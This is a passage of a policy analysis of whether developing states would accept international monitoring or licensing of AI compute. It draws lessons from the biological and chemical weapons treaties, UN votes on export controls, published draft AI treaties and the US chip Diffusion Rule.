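# Would developing states accept compute verification or licensing? Lessons from biological and chemical weapons treaties

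## Compute, verification and the weapons treaties used for comparison

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many proposals for governing the most capable systems by international agreement focus on compute. Governments or an international body would track large stocks of AI chips, or require developers to get permission before a very large training run. Such an agreement would need the consent of states that own few chips, many of which already see richer countries' export controls as a way of keeping technology from them.

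No compute treaty exists, so the best evidence on whether states that think this way would join an arrangement to monitor or license compute comes chiefly from the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Parties to the biological treaty have argued for three decades over laboratory inspections and refusals to export. They were still divided over exports in August 2026, when a working group met in Geneva to discuss strengthening the treaty. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record of the talks by CBW Events, reports that exporting countries wanted to keep sovereign control over transfers, while importing countries wanted a way to counter refusals. The chair, a Brazilian ambassador, asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to look for wording that everyone could accept.

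### What compute is and who controls it

To train a model, developers repeatedly adjust billions of internal numbers until the outputs improve. Engineers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It runs on AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, ten thousand such chips running for a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A rule can set a number of operations as a compute threshold and apply only to training runs above it. A threshold can also be a number of chips in one place.

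The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives several reasons to build rules on chips rather than on data or algorithms. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) needs enormous amounts of compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips sit in large data centres, which are easier to find than an algorithm. They can be counted, and they can be withheld because a chip cannot be copied the way a file can. A single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

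The supply chain is concentrated because making advanced chips takes a great deal of money and expertise. A factory for leading-edge chips can cost tens of billions of dollars. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers buy, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only seller of the lithography machines that print the chips' finest features. A government with authority over one of these firms can strongly influence which countries get advanced chips.

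The Scientific Advisory Board counts this in favour of verification, because a system would need the agreement of fewer players. That seems right technically, but it is politically awkward because most of the states whose consent a worldwide agreement would need are not among those players. The board partly concedes this when it notes that compute is contested because chips can be withheld, and that some countries have already put export controls on them.

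### Export control, licence, monitoring, verification

A state subject to these four has good reason to distinguish between them, though people who write about compute governance often do not. For example, a hypothetical company in Ghana might plan a data centre with 20,000 advanced chips to train models in West African languages.

Because the chips come from abroad, the supplier's government must first decide, under its export controls, whether they may leave. Ghana has made no commitment it could be accused of breaking, and it has no vote on the application. If the supplier's government refuses, the company may never learn why, and Ghana will usually have no neutral body to appeal to.

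Compute licensing would require the Ghanaian company to get an authority's permission to hold that many chips, or to start a training run above the threshold. This differs from an export licence, which the seller obtains from its own government. A licence granted by a Ghanaian regulator, under a rule that every country applies, would resemble a permit for a chemical plant, while Ghana would see little difference between a licence granted by Washington and an export control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sketches a version in which a developer would notify its host government or a designated international body before training, and the company renting out the chips would check the notification before giving access to them.

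Monitoring means only observation. A data centre draws power and appears on satellite images, and a cloud provider keeps records of who rents what. A foreign intelligence service can do some of this monitoring without any agreement, but it may not learn much. The board points out that even a tamper-detecting power meter on the chips cannot show what computation they are running.

Verification means checking whether a state has kept a commitment. If Ghana joined a treaty whose members promise to declare every data centre above a certain size, other states, or an international body acting for them, would compare its declaration with the facts, perhaps by sending people to count chips. The board uses the word more loosely, for any means by which one party can attest to the actions of another, including a company's safety tests, but the narrower sense is the one that matters for treaties. Verification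 in this sense is supposed to be mutual. Jonathan Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, an account from about 2002 of an attempt to add inspections to that treaty, calls it the "golden rule" of multilateral arms control that rights and obligations apply equally to all who take part. Under that rule, a treaty that let inspectors into a data centre in Accra would also let them into one in Texas. States care about equal treatment. At the Geneva talks in August 2026, India suggested text requiring any verification arrangement to operate in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner", according to CBW Events.

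Designers of real schemes tend to combine the four, which makes them harder to tell apart. The Scientific Advisory Board observes that a licensing system could create an incentive to comply by reserving compute for certified developers from participating countries. Ghana might then have to sign or go without that compute. A supplier could also sell only chips that report their own location, in which case Ghana would accept monitoring without the supplier accepting any obligation in return. A government that distrusts export controls can therefore reasonably distrust verification as well, because a verification scheme can come with an export control attached.

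The combination could also work in Ghana's favour. The board suggests that trusted verification might make it easier to share AI technology around the world. This is plausible because a supplier that can check what happens to its chips has less reason to withhold them. But the technology does not guarantee that suppliers would respond this way, so the terms of the agreement would have to guarantee it.

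### Which states are meant

"Developing states" here means those that identify with either of two overlapping coalitions, the Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM). The Group of 77 promotes their economic interests at the United Nations. The NAM, which grew out of the Cold War among states that wanted to join neither bloc, is the one that matters in weapons talks. At meetings on the biological treaty, it forms the core of the "Group of the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States". *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), puts more than 120 countries in this group. A coordinator speaks for them all. The Western Group's 33 members are the United States, Canada, Western European states, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, as well as Argentina, South Korea and Türkiye. There is also an Eastern European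 Group, which Russia left in 2022 to become officially a "Group of One".

Claims about what "the developing states want" are nearly always too simple, because states that share a spokesman can have different interests. India and Mexico sit with the developing states in these talks but also belong to the Australia Group, the suppliers' club that many importers resent. In the current working group, most delegations broadly support the direction of the draft report, but CBW Events reports that Iran, along with Russia, has raised objections in recent sessions.

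China needs separate treatment. UNODA notes that it belongs to the "NAM and Other States" group but is not a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, and many statements at the United Nations are made on behalf of "the Group of 77 and China". China often sides with importing countries against export controls and is itself a main target of those controls. But Chinese companies train some of the world's strongest AI models, and China is building its own chip industry. A compute threshold set at the frontier would bind Chinese developers immediately, while most other countries in China's Geneva group could not afford to run anything close to it. Their shared dislike of export controls is therefore weak evidence that they would want the same compute agreement.

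### Two treaties and a suppliers' group

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or weapons designed to deliver them. Because the test is purpose, the same microbe can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. The treaty has no inspection system. A party that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, and parties are meant to file yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. The most reports filed in one year is 113, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*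 (2025). The unit is the treaty's only standing body, and in 2022 the parties agreed to raise its staff from three to four. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) lists 189 parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed or ratified.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and obliges parties to destroy any they have. Unlike the BWC, it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which carries out routine inspections and oversees the destruction of stockpiles. A party can also demand a challenge inspection "anywhere on the territory of another State Party" (India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention,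 *Information About the Convention*). The OPCW has 193 member states (OPCW, *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons*). Israel has signed but not ratified the convention, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined it, according to the Arms Control Association.

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among suppliers, not based on a treaty. Australia convened it in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and the Australian Foreign Minister's *40th anniversary of the Australia Group* (2025) traces its growth from 15 countries to 42 and the European Union. Participants agree on common lists of sensitive chemicals, organisms and equipment, and each applies the lists through its own export controls. The group does not conduct inspections. Its members "maintain sovereign control" over licensing and judge the risks for themselves, according to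 the chair's statement from the Australia Group (2026). Existing participants admit new ones by consensus, and the WTO names Mexico (2013) and India (2018) as the latest countries to join. Unbound Medicine's *Australia Group (AG)* does not list China as a member.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, has slightly more members than the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has none, so these figures do not suggest that inspections deter states from joining. The BWC's 189 parties are also weak evidence that states want verification, because joining requires little of them. They do not have to receive inspectors or set up a national authority, and UNODA estimates that Chad's share of the running costs would be 64 US dollars.

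### Giving up the weapon and keeping the technology

Both treaties rest on the same basic bargain, in which a state renounces the weapon and keeps a right to the peaceful technology. The right is needed because the technology is dual-use, meaning that it can serve peaceful or harmful ends. A fermenter, for example, can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. A country with no drug industry that signs a ban gives up a weapon it probably never had, and it may also lose access to fermenters if exporters worry about misuse. The treaty right is meant to protect it from that loss.

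Article X of the BWC provides for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The BWC Implementation Support Unit says parties must facilitate this exchange and have the right to take part in it. The chemical treaty has a similar clause, which FAS's *Article XI* reproduces. Parties must apply the treaty in a way that "avoids hampering" one another's economic or technological development, and they have the right to research, develop and produce chemicals for purposes the treaty allows.

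Neither promise is unconditional. Article III of the BWC forbids parties to help anyone acquire biological weapons. An exporter that refuses to ship a fermenter can cite Article III in its defence, and the buyer can object under Article X. In practice the exporter decides what is "possible", and the BWC has no organisation that could review its decision. The OPCW, which faces the same tension in chemistry, calls upholding the ban while promoting trade "a very delicate balancing-act".

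Some writers on AI already see this bargain as a model. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security arrangements, including the BWC and the CWC, and concluded that agreements attract states by sharing benefits. They suggest that an AI agreement might do this by sharing safe applications of the technology. The history of Article X gives some reason to doubt that a government that wants chips would accept applications instead.

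The other half of the bargain is even harder to apply to compute. Parties to the BWC renounce weapons that hardly any state admits to wanting, but a compute threshold doesn't single out weapons. A very large training run may produce a dangerous system or a useful one, and often one that is both, so a state that accepts limits on such runs gives up some of the peaceful technology that the weapons treaties promised not to restrict.

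## What a compute agreement would require of a state with few chips

The threshold negotiators set would be the main factor in how much peaceful technology a state gave up. A high threshold would affect almost no developing states, but a low one would cover universities and start-ups, so inspectors would need access to many more places.

### Whom a threshold reaches

Thresholds in law and published proposals differ widely. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties once the training of a general-purpose model has used more than 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10^26. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval above 10^22. It was written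 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people.

A compute threshold is easier to picture as a number of chips than as a number of operations. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second if a developer gets 40 per cent of its rated speed. That is about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so dividing a threshold by 3.5 × 10^21 gives the number of H100s a developer would need to reach it in 100 days. The prices below assume that sixteen H100s cost 500,000 US dollars, which is Scher and colleagues' estimate for 2025. They exclude buildings, power and networking.

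| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-class chips for a 100-day run | Approximate price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | $900 million |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | $90 million |
| 10^24 | 290 | $9 million |
| 10^22 | 3 | $90,000 |

The hypothetical company in Ghana with 20,000 chips would stay under 10^26 FLOP in a 100-day run but exceed it in a 145-day run. Apart from China, very few developing states have a company that could train on even this scale. A large university or a telephone company could afford the 290 chips needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. BLOOM, an open multilingual language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is about 170 H100s for 100 days. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could still train a model like it, but only with foreign approval. A research group with three chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about 100 days.

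The high threshold affects so few states because AI data centres are unevenly spread. Scher and colleagues say most frontier development is centred in the United States and China. Ansari cites work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who place many other countries in a "Compute South" that has less chance to shape how AI systems develop. Countries in their "Compute Desert" have little chance of influencing AI through compute rules. These groupings can quickly become outdated, since one large foreign-owned data centre would be enough to move a small country into a different group.

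The chip counts also go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues assume that developers use a less precise 8-bit number format and get half the rated speed, so each H100 does about two and a half times as much work. On that assumption, 10^26 FLOP takes about 11,700 chips instead of 29,000. A new chip twice as fast would halve that number. A rule that counts chips therefore needs a standard unit, and the MIRI draft uses "H100-equivalents". By that measure, the owner of a single rack-sized server of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would have to declare it as a cluster.

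For a state that is exempt today, better algorithms are probably the bigger worry. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. To keep covering the same capability, a treaty body would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, or from 29,000 chips to about 1,100. A government could sign believing that the rule applied to a few American and Chinese companies and find within one parliamentary term that it covered its own companies. There is also pressure to raise the threshold, because frontier training runs keep growing and a fixed threshold covers more of them each year. A state with few chips should therefore care at least as much about who can change the threshold as about where it starts.

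### Who would run the system

The MIRI draft makes the United States and China the only initial members of an Executive Council, and the two can amend the treaty by agreement between themselves. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. The head of the treaty's technical body can also change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

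The Council's members pay the regular budget, so Ghana would not have to fund the inspectors. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can change the rules as fast as AI changes, but they allow for more members later. They call their numbers guesses and admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. A government that resents foreign decisions about which chips it may buy would, by joining, also let two foreign governments change its obligations.

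Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, leave the question of who decides open. Their paper, mostly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, is about how to check compliance with whatever rules states choose. An inspector has to confirm that the declared chips did what their owner claims, and also that nobody has hidden other chips. The paper proposes six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

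- security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips run;
- network taps, which could intercept the data that chips exchange;
- analogue sensors, which could measure power use, for example, for comparison with the declared work;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

On-chip security might mean replacing chips that are not secure enough, while taps and sensors could be added to existing ones. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round all three until research makes substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little equipment, but the government has to let outsiders question its engineers and must not punish employees who report it. Intelligence gathering may need no cooperation from the suspected state, and it favours governments with satellites and large agencies.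 Other states would watch Ghana this way far more than it could watch them, and Ghana would have trouble checking an accusation based on another country's secret intelligence.

Baker and colleagues limit their scope to thousands of high-end chips running for several months, or roughly 10^25 FLOP and above. They add that a limit in the hundreds of thousands of chips may be practical. Most developing states would have no declared data centre to inspect under such a rule. But every party, even a state with no AI industry, would have to show that nobody there has hidden chips.

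An older proposal focuses on governments rather than data centres. In August 2023, Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a "jurisdictional certification approach" to civilian AI, in a report that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites. Reviewers would judge whether a country's regulation meets a common standard and leave its regulator to deal with the companies. Ansari describes a similar arrangement in finance, the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. This should be less intrusive for a state with few chips, since reviewers would look at laws and the regulator's files before inspecting machines. The drawback is that a verdict on a jurisdiction applies to everyone in it. If certification decided who could buy chips, a careful university could lose access because its parliament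 had not passed the required law.

### Declaring chips, reporting runs and admitting inspectors

The MIRI draft describes the duties in the most detail, and they could be demanding. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, Ghana would have to find every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s and bring it into a declared facility. It would have to keep a register of the chips' locations, number, types and interconnections, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips, even within the country, would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction.

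Much of the burden would fall on the state and on the owners of small clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The search would be hardest in countries where all the clusters are small. Large data centres could stay where they are if their owners fitted monitoring equipment, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to a manageable number of shared sites, and their owners would use them remotely. A university in Kumasi with an unreliable internet connection would lose more from this than one in Boston. The state would also reveal a fairly complete map of its computing, including machines that belong to its army or intelligence service.

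Reporting a training run would expose more. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, Ghana would have to give the technical body access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. It would face delay and uncertainty, and the state would reveal whatever was in the data, which for a West African language model might include court records or recordings of patients. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data, and Ghana would supervise and log the technical body's access. But the technical body would also share information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing, and the developer's strongest competitors are American and Chinese.

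A lighter reporting duty is possible. Ansari notes that the EU, American and British systems have all relied on developers' own figures, and that none of these governments has set up an independent technical check. (The American reporting rule lapsed when the government revoked the order behind it in January 2025.) Declarations accepted without checks put little burden on companies, but other states learn little from them, so an agreement between rivals would probably need more.

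The MIRI draft would require continuous verification at declared sites. The methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. The Executive Council could also call for challenge inspections. The host would then have 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime foreign officials could search vehicles leaving it. The host would have a say in choosing the inspectors, and no party would have to accept more than twenty challenge inspections a year.

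Ghana could request a challenge inspection in Texas, but the Council acts by consensus, so the United States could block it. China could also block inspections of its sites, but Ghana could not. This is hard to reconcile with the "equal and non-discriminatory" verification that India requested in the biological weapons talks. The Council's budget would cover the treaty's staff, but the host would presumably pay for escorts, secure rooms and lost working time. Inspectors might also see unrelated work on the same machines. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, which would mostly help states with large military data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that parties may see such differences as unfair.

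### Chips that report, licences and transfers

Ansari's review of twenty hardware-level mechanisms suggests that a treaty in the next few years would have to rely on foreign inspectors rather than on chips that report on themselves. He rates how close each mechanism is to use. Physical inspection is available now. Software that checks a chip's location needs some engineering but no fundamental research. Tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations do not yet exist as working prototypes, and one estimate that Ansari cites gives them 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. The ratings are his own reading of published work, not the judgment of a panel of engineers.

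A location check times how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends a cryptographic challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Brass and Aarne, whom Ansari cites, estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than a million dollars over several years. A chip designer or treaty body could easily pay that. But the method may work less well over poor networks. If a chip in Ghana took 40 milliseconds to reply to a server in Accra, the server could place it only within 6,000 kilometres, an area that includes London. A state with slow connections could then look suspicious even if it had not moved any chips.

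A location check by itself shows where a chip is but not what it is doing. Meters and logs would reveal more about its work, and some designs could also stop the chip. In one scheme, a chip falls to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. The MIRI draft lists remote deactivation by the Executive Council among its possible methods. Someone else could then switch off a machine the importer had paid for, perhaps in an unrelated dispute. Ansari expects many states to find such a power unacceptable if it is centralised, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, cannot shut down a member's facilities remotely. Some engineers have proposed requiring a majority of a group of governments to approve a licence, but nobody has worked out the design in detail.

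Domestic licensing leaves more authority with the state, but Ghana would need a law, a regulator and staff who could tell an AI training run from a weather model. Much of that cost would be the same for ten clusters as for a thousand. Few governments have begun to regulate compute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the European Union and South Korea combine a definition of general-purpose AI with a numerical threshold. The EU's threshold creates duties for developers but doesn't require them to get permission, so a licensing requirement would be new law in most places.

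Cloud companies could do some of the monitoring. They already record chip-hours for billing, and Ansari describes a proposal for them to warn a regulator when a customer nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's code. The state would then collect customers' identities and project sizes, which it might have to pass on. A determined developer could split a run between providers. A run the size of BLOOM's could in theory be broken into 58 pieces of 10^22 FLOP, and a Ghanaian regulator would see only the pieces inside Ghana unless other countries shared their records.

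The last duty would require states that import chips to enforce export controls. Under the MIRI draft, parties would normally refuse to send AI chips or chip-making equipment to states outside the treaty. Parties would also need authorisation to send those states any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in most phones and laptops. If Togo stayed out, Ghana's customs service would have to check electronics crossing a busy border, and Ghanaian traders would lose some of that trade. Ghana would also reveal its trade records, although analysts can already trace some chip smuggling through published customs data. In return, sales of AI chips between parties would carry a presumption of approval. Sales of chip-making equipment would still need the Council's consent, so a member that hoped to build its own chip industry would depend on the United States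 and China for permission.

### Whether a coalition of suppliers needs wider consent

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states, including reluctant ones. If so, developing states' views of these duties may hardly matter. A country outside the agreement would struggle to build a frontier system unless somebody inside sold it the parts, and the suppliers include TSMC, ASML and the two or three companies that dominate high-bandwidth memory. But Scher and colleagues also insist that a halt has to reach every country, because otherwise the next developer would catch up with the United States and China, probably in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore have to impose the halt on states that had not agreed to it.

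A coalition could largely control the use of new chips without the agreement of states that have few. Under the MIRI draft, a start-up in a non-party state could still rent chips in a party's data centre, where the treaty body would monitor their use, so the rule would apply to a Ghanaian developer even if Ghana hadn't signed. Data centres in non-party states would be a problem for the coalition, because companies can move work to a less regulated country and chips installed before the treaty would keep running after sales stopped. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years, so this gap would narrow. Until then, a state with a large foreign-owned data centre would have something to bargain with, unlike a state with no chips.

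Whether other suppliers emerge depends heavily on China. Ansari estimates that the suppliers' control of advanced chip manufacturing could weaken by about 2032 or last until about 2036, and cites a model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own chip industry. A treaty that included China would bind the most likely alternative seller. A purely Western coalition would leave China free to supply any state the coalition shut out, which would greatly weaken the argument that suppliers can act alone. Training across scattered sites is another risk. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) over ordinary internet connections, but these models are still small, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training.

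Inspectors, however, cannot lawfully enter a country that has not let them in. From outside, the coalition would have satellites, thermal images, power data and spies, which may be enough to find 10,000 H100s. That is about a third of what a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need, so outsiders might be able to police that threshold. They could not police a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because a run of that size would need only about 290 chips over the same period, and those fit in one room. Only the host government, with its sales records and police, is likely to find them, and only if it wants to. Wider consent therefore matters little for a rule that affects only the largest developers, but a great deal for one that reaches universities, which is also the rule that developing states have the most reason to refuse.

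The MIRI draft provides for sanctions against states that do refuse and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. Parties would agree not to retaliate. Any unauthorised run above the limit would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable all its larger clusters. The threat of sanctions or strikes might deter a government from hosting a very large data centre. A threat to bomb a university over 290 chips is hard to believe, and it would not help anyone find the chips.

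## How developing states have responded to chip export controls

If outsiders cannot find a small cluster, somebody has to persuade the host government to look for it. The case for expecting developing states to refuse has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developing states see export controls as a way of denying them technology.
2. They would see compute verification as more of the same.
3. So they will not join a compute agreement.

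Governments have gone on record about the first premise many times. The second is a prediction, and the closest test is what governments have agreed to when an exporter offered them chips with conditions. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because governments regularly join arrangements they resent when staying out would be worse for them.

Chip export controls are mainly American. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the licence requirement to about forty other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Vietnam, largely because it feared that chips sold there would end up in China.

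### The vote on peaceful uses

China has done the most to turn complaints about export controls into votes. In 2021 it persuaded the UN General Assembly to adopt a resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, and the Assembly adopted further versions in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The disarmament committee approved the latest version at the end of October, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), and the full Assembly adopted it in early December. Chinese officials said both results showed wide support.

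The 2024 vote shows which countries agree with China. The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), a report by its disarmament committee, contains the full text and each country's vote. The text recalls the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties and repeats the biological treaty's phrase about the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and materials. It asks states not to keep restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. The most contentious paragraph expresses concern at "undue and increasing restrictions on exports", especially to developing countries, and at attempts to impose them through "non-proliferation control arrangements", which would include the Australia Group.

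The committee approved the whole text by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions. In a separate vote, it kept the paragraph about export restrictions by 87 to 53, with 22 abstentions. The states voting against were mostly Western and included nearly every major exporter of advanced technology except China.

| State | Whole text | Paragraph on export restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, Indonesia, Malaysia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | For | For |
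| Brazil, Iran, Singapore, UAE | For | Abstained |
| Kenya, Vietnam | For | Did not vote |
| Chile, Mexico, Philippines | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | Against |
| Argentina | Against | Against |

So the first premise is true of most developing states, though several of the most important ones for AI held back. India held back the most. It even voted against a paragraph that only encouraged further talks and perhaps some guiding principles, while Brazil, Singapore and the UAE voted for it. The committee's report doesn't include reasons for the votes, but India belongs to the Australia Group and was probably unwilling to condemn arrangements it had worked for years to join. Mexico, also a member, abstained on every vote.

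Abstaining on the paragraph didn't necessarily show sympathy for exporters. Iran abstained, and few governments complain more about export denials. The fall from 102 votes to 87 also makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. Only five of the states that supported the whole text abstained on the paragraph, while eleven others, including Kenya and Vietnam, didn't vote on it.

Thirty-four delegations joined China in sponsoring the 2024 text, including Pakistan, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Cuba and Russia. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the UAE did not. Most of the sponsors have very few AI chips, so the governments backing the complaint are generally not the ones with large orders waiting for an American licence.

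None of this was about chips in particular. The 2024 text doesn't mention AI, and a government that voted for it may have been thinking of vaccines or reactors. But in December 2026 China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, linked the new resolution to the widening gap in AI between rich and poor countries and said that building a technological "iron curtain" was unpopular (Wan and Cao, 2026, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, for the state news agency Xinhua). China is a target of the chip controls, so it has an obvious interest in presenting a vote about technology in general as a vote on those controls.

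The resolution also gives a reason to doubt the second premise. The paragraph just after the complaint about exports states that "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements" are the best way to deal with proliferation. The states that dislike suppliers' clubs thus say they want treaties instead. A compute agreement open to all states, with the same rules for each, would fit that description better than any export control does. The MIRI draft would not fit it, because it reserves powers for the United States and China.

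### Statements about AI itself

In November 2026, the General Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on the UN's press release. The United States and the European Union objected. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, apparently based on a Russian diplomat's account, so the UN's figure is safer to use.

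Russia's draft UN resolution on AI warns against a handful of companies and states monopolising the technology and calls for wider access for developing countries (Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026)). The draft does not cover military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December (CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026)). Russia's deputy ambassador told Russian media that Western delegations had most strongly resisted the passages on technology transfer and development aid.

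Seventy-nine votes is well under half of the UN's 193 members, and fewer than China's resolution got in 2024. The comparison with China's resolution is rough because the sponsors and subjects differed, and some governments probably abstained because they didn't want to support anything Russian. Life.ru's *Россия добилась одобрения проекта резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* lists China, India and Brazil among the supporters. This is a single Russian outlet reporting a Russian success, but if it is right, India voted against monopoly in AI two years after it voted against a complaint about export restrictions. The two votes are compatible, because a government can want more chips without wanting to attack the supplier groups it belongs to.

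Resolutions without accusations get much more support. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on AI capacity-building that July, both without a vote. By Vedomosti's count, 140 countries supported the Chinese resolution. Developing states were evidently happy to accept help from either side.

Declarations by their own coalitions are similar in tone. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, the Group of 77 and China rejected "technological monopolies" that hold back developing countries. In July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group built around Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro that called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and for developing countries to have fairer access to the technology. Leaders sign many such declarations, and every member has to accept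 the wording, so the declarations are better evidence of what members will not object to than of what any one of them would spend money on.

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally planned for Shanghai. A year later the organisation was in an "intensive preparatory phase", according to *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University. China has presented it mainly as a way of sharing technology and coordinating rules. If the organisation offered members cheap computing without inspections, it would compete with any compute treaty for the attention of poorer states, but it could make that offer only if China had chips to spare.

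India put access at the centre of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly had set up a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with a scientific panel. It planned the forum's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Every member state can speak at the Dialogue, but the forum cannot make binding rules and does not cover military AI.

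All these texts focus on access, but developing governments also recognise the dangers. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all signed the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They have devoted far more of their diplomatic effort to getting the technology than to limiting it.

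### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. This export control would have been the closest thing yet to worldwide compute licensing, and it would have forced most developing states to decide which conditions they could accept.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen close allies could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. All other countries were in the middle tier, including almost all the other developing states as well as Israel, Switzerland and Poland. Each middle-tier country was limited to roughly 50,000 H100-class chips through the end of 2027, but its government could double that limit by signing an agreement with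 Washington on export controls and technology security.

That ceiling was generous for a country with one data centre but tight for a large economy. By the rough arithmetic used earlier, 50,000 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, enough for a training run above even the highest of the proposed thresholds. But India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same ceiling as a country of one million, and it also needed those chips to run AI models for hospitals, banks and other users.

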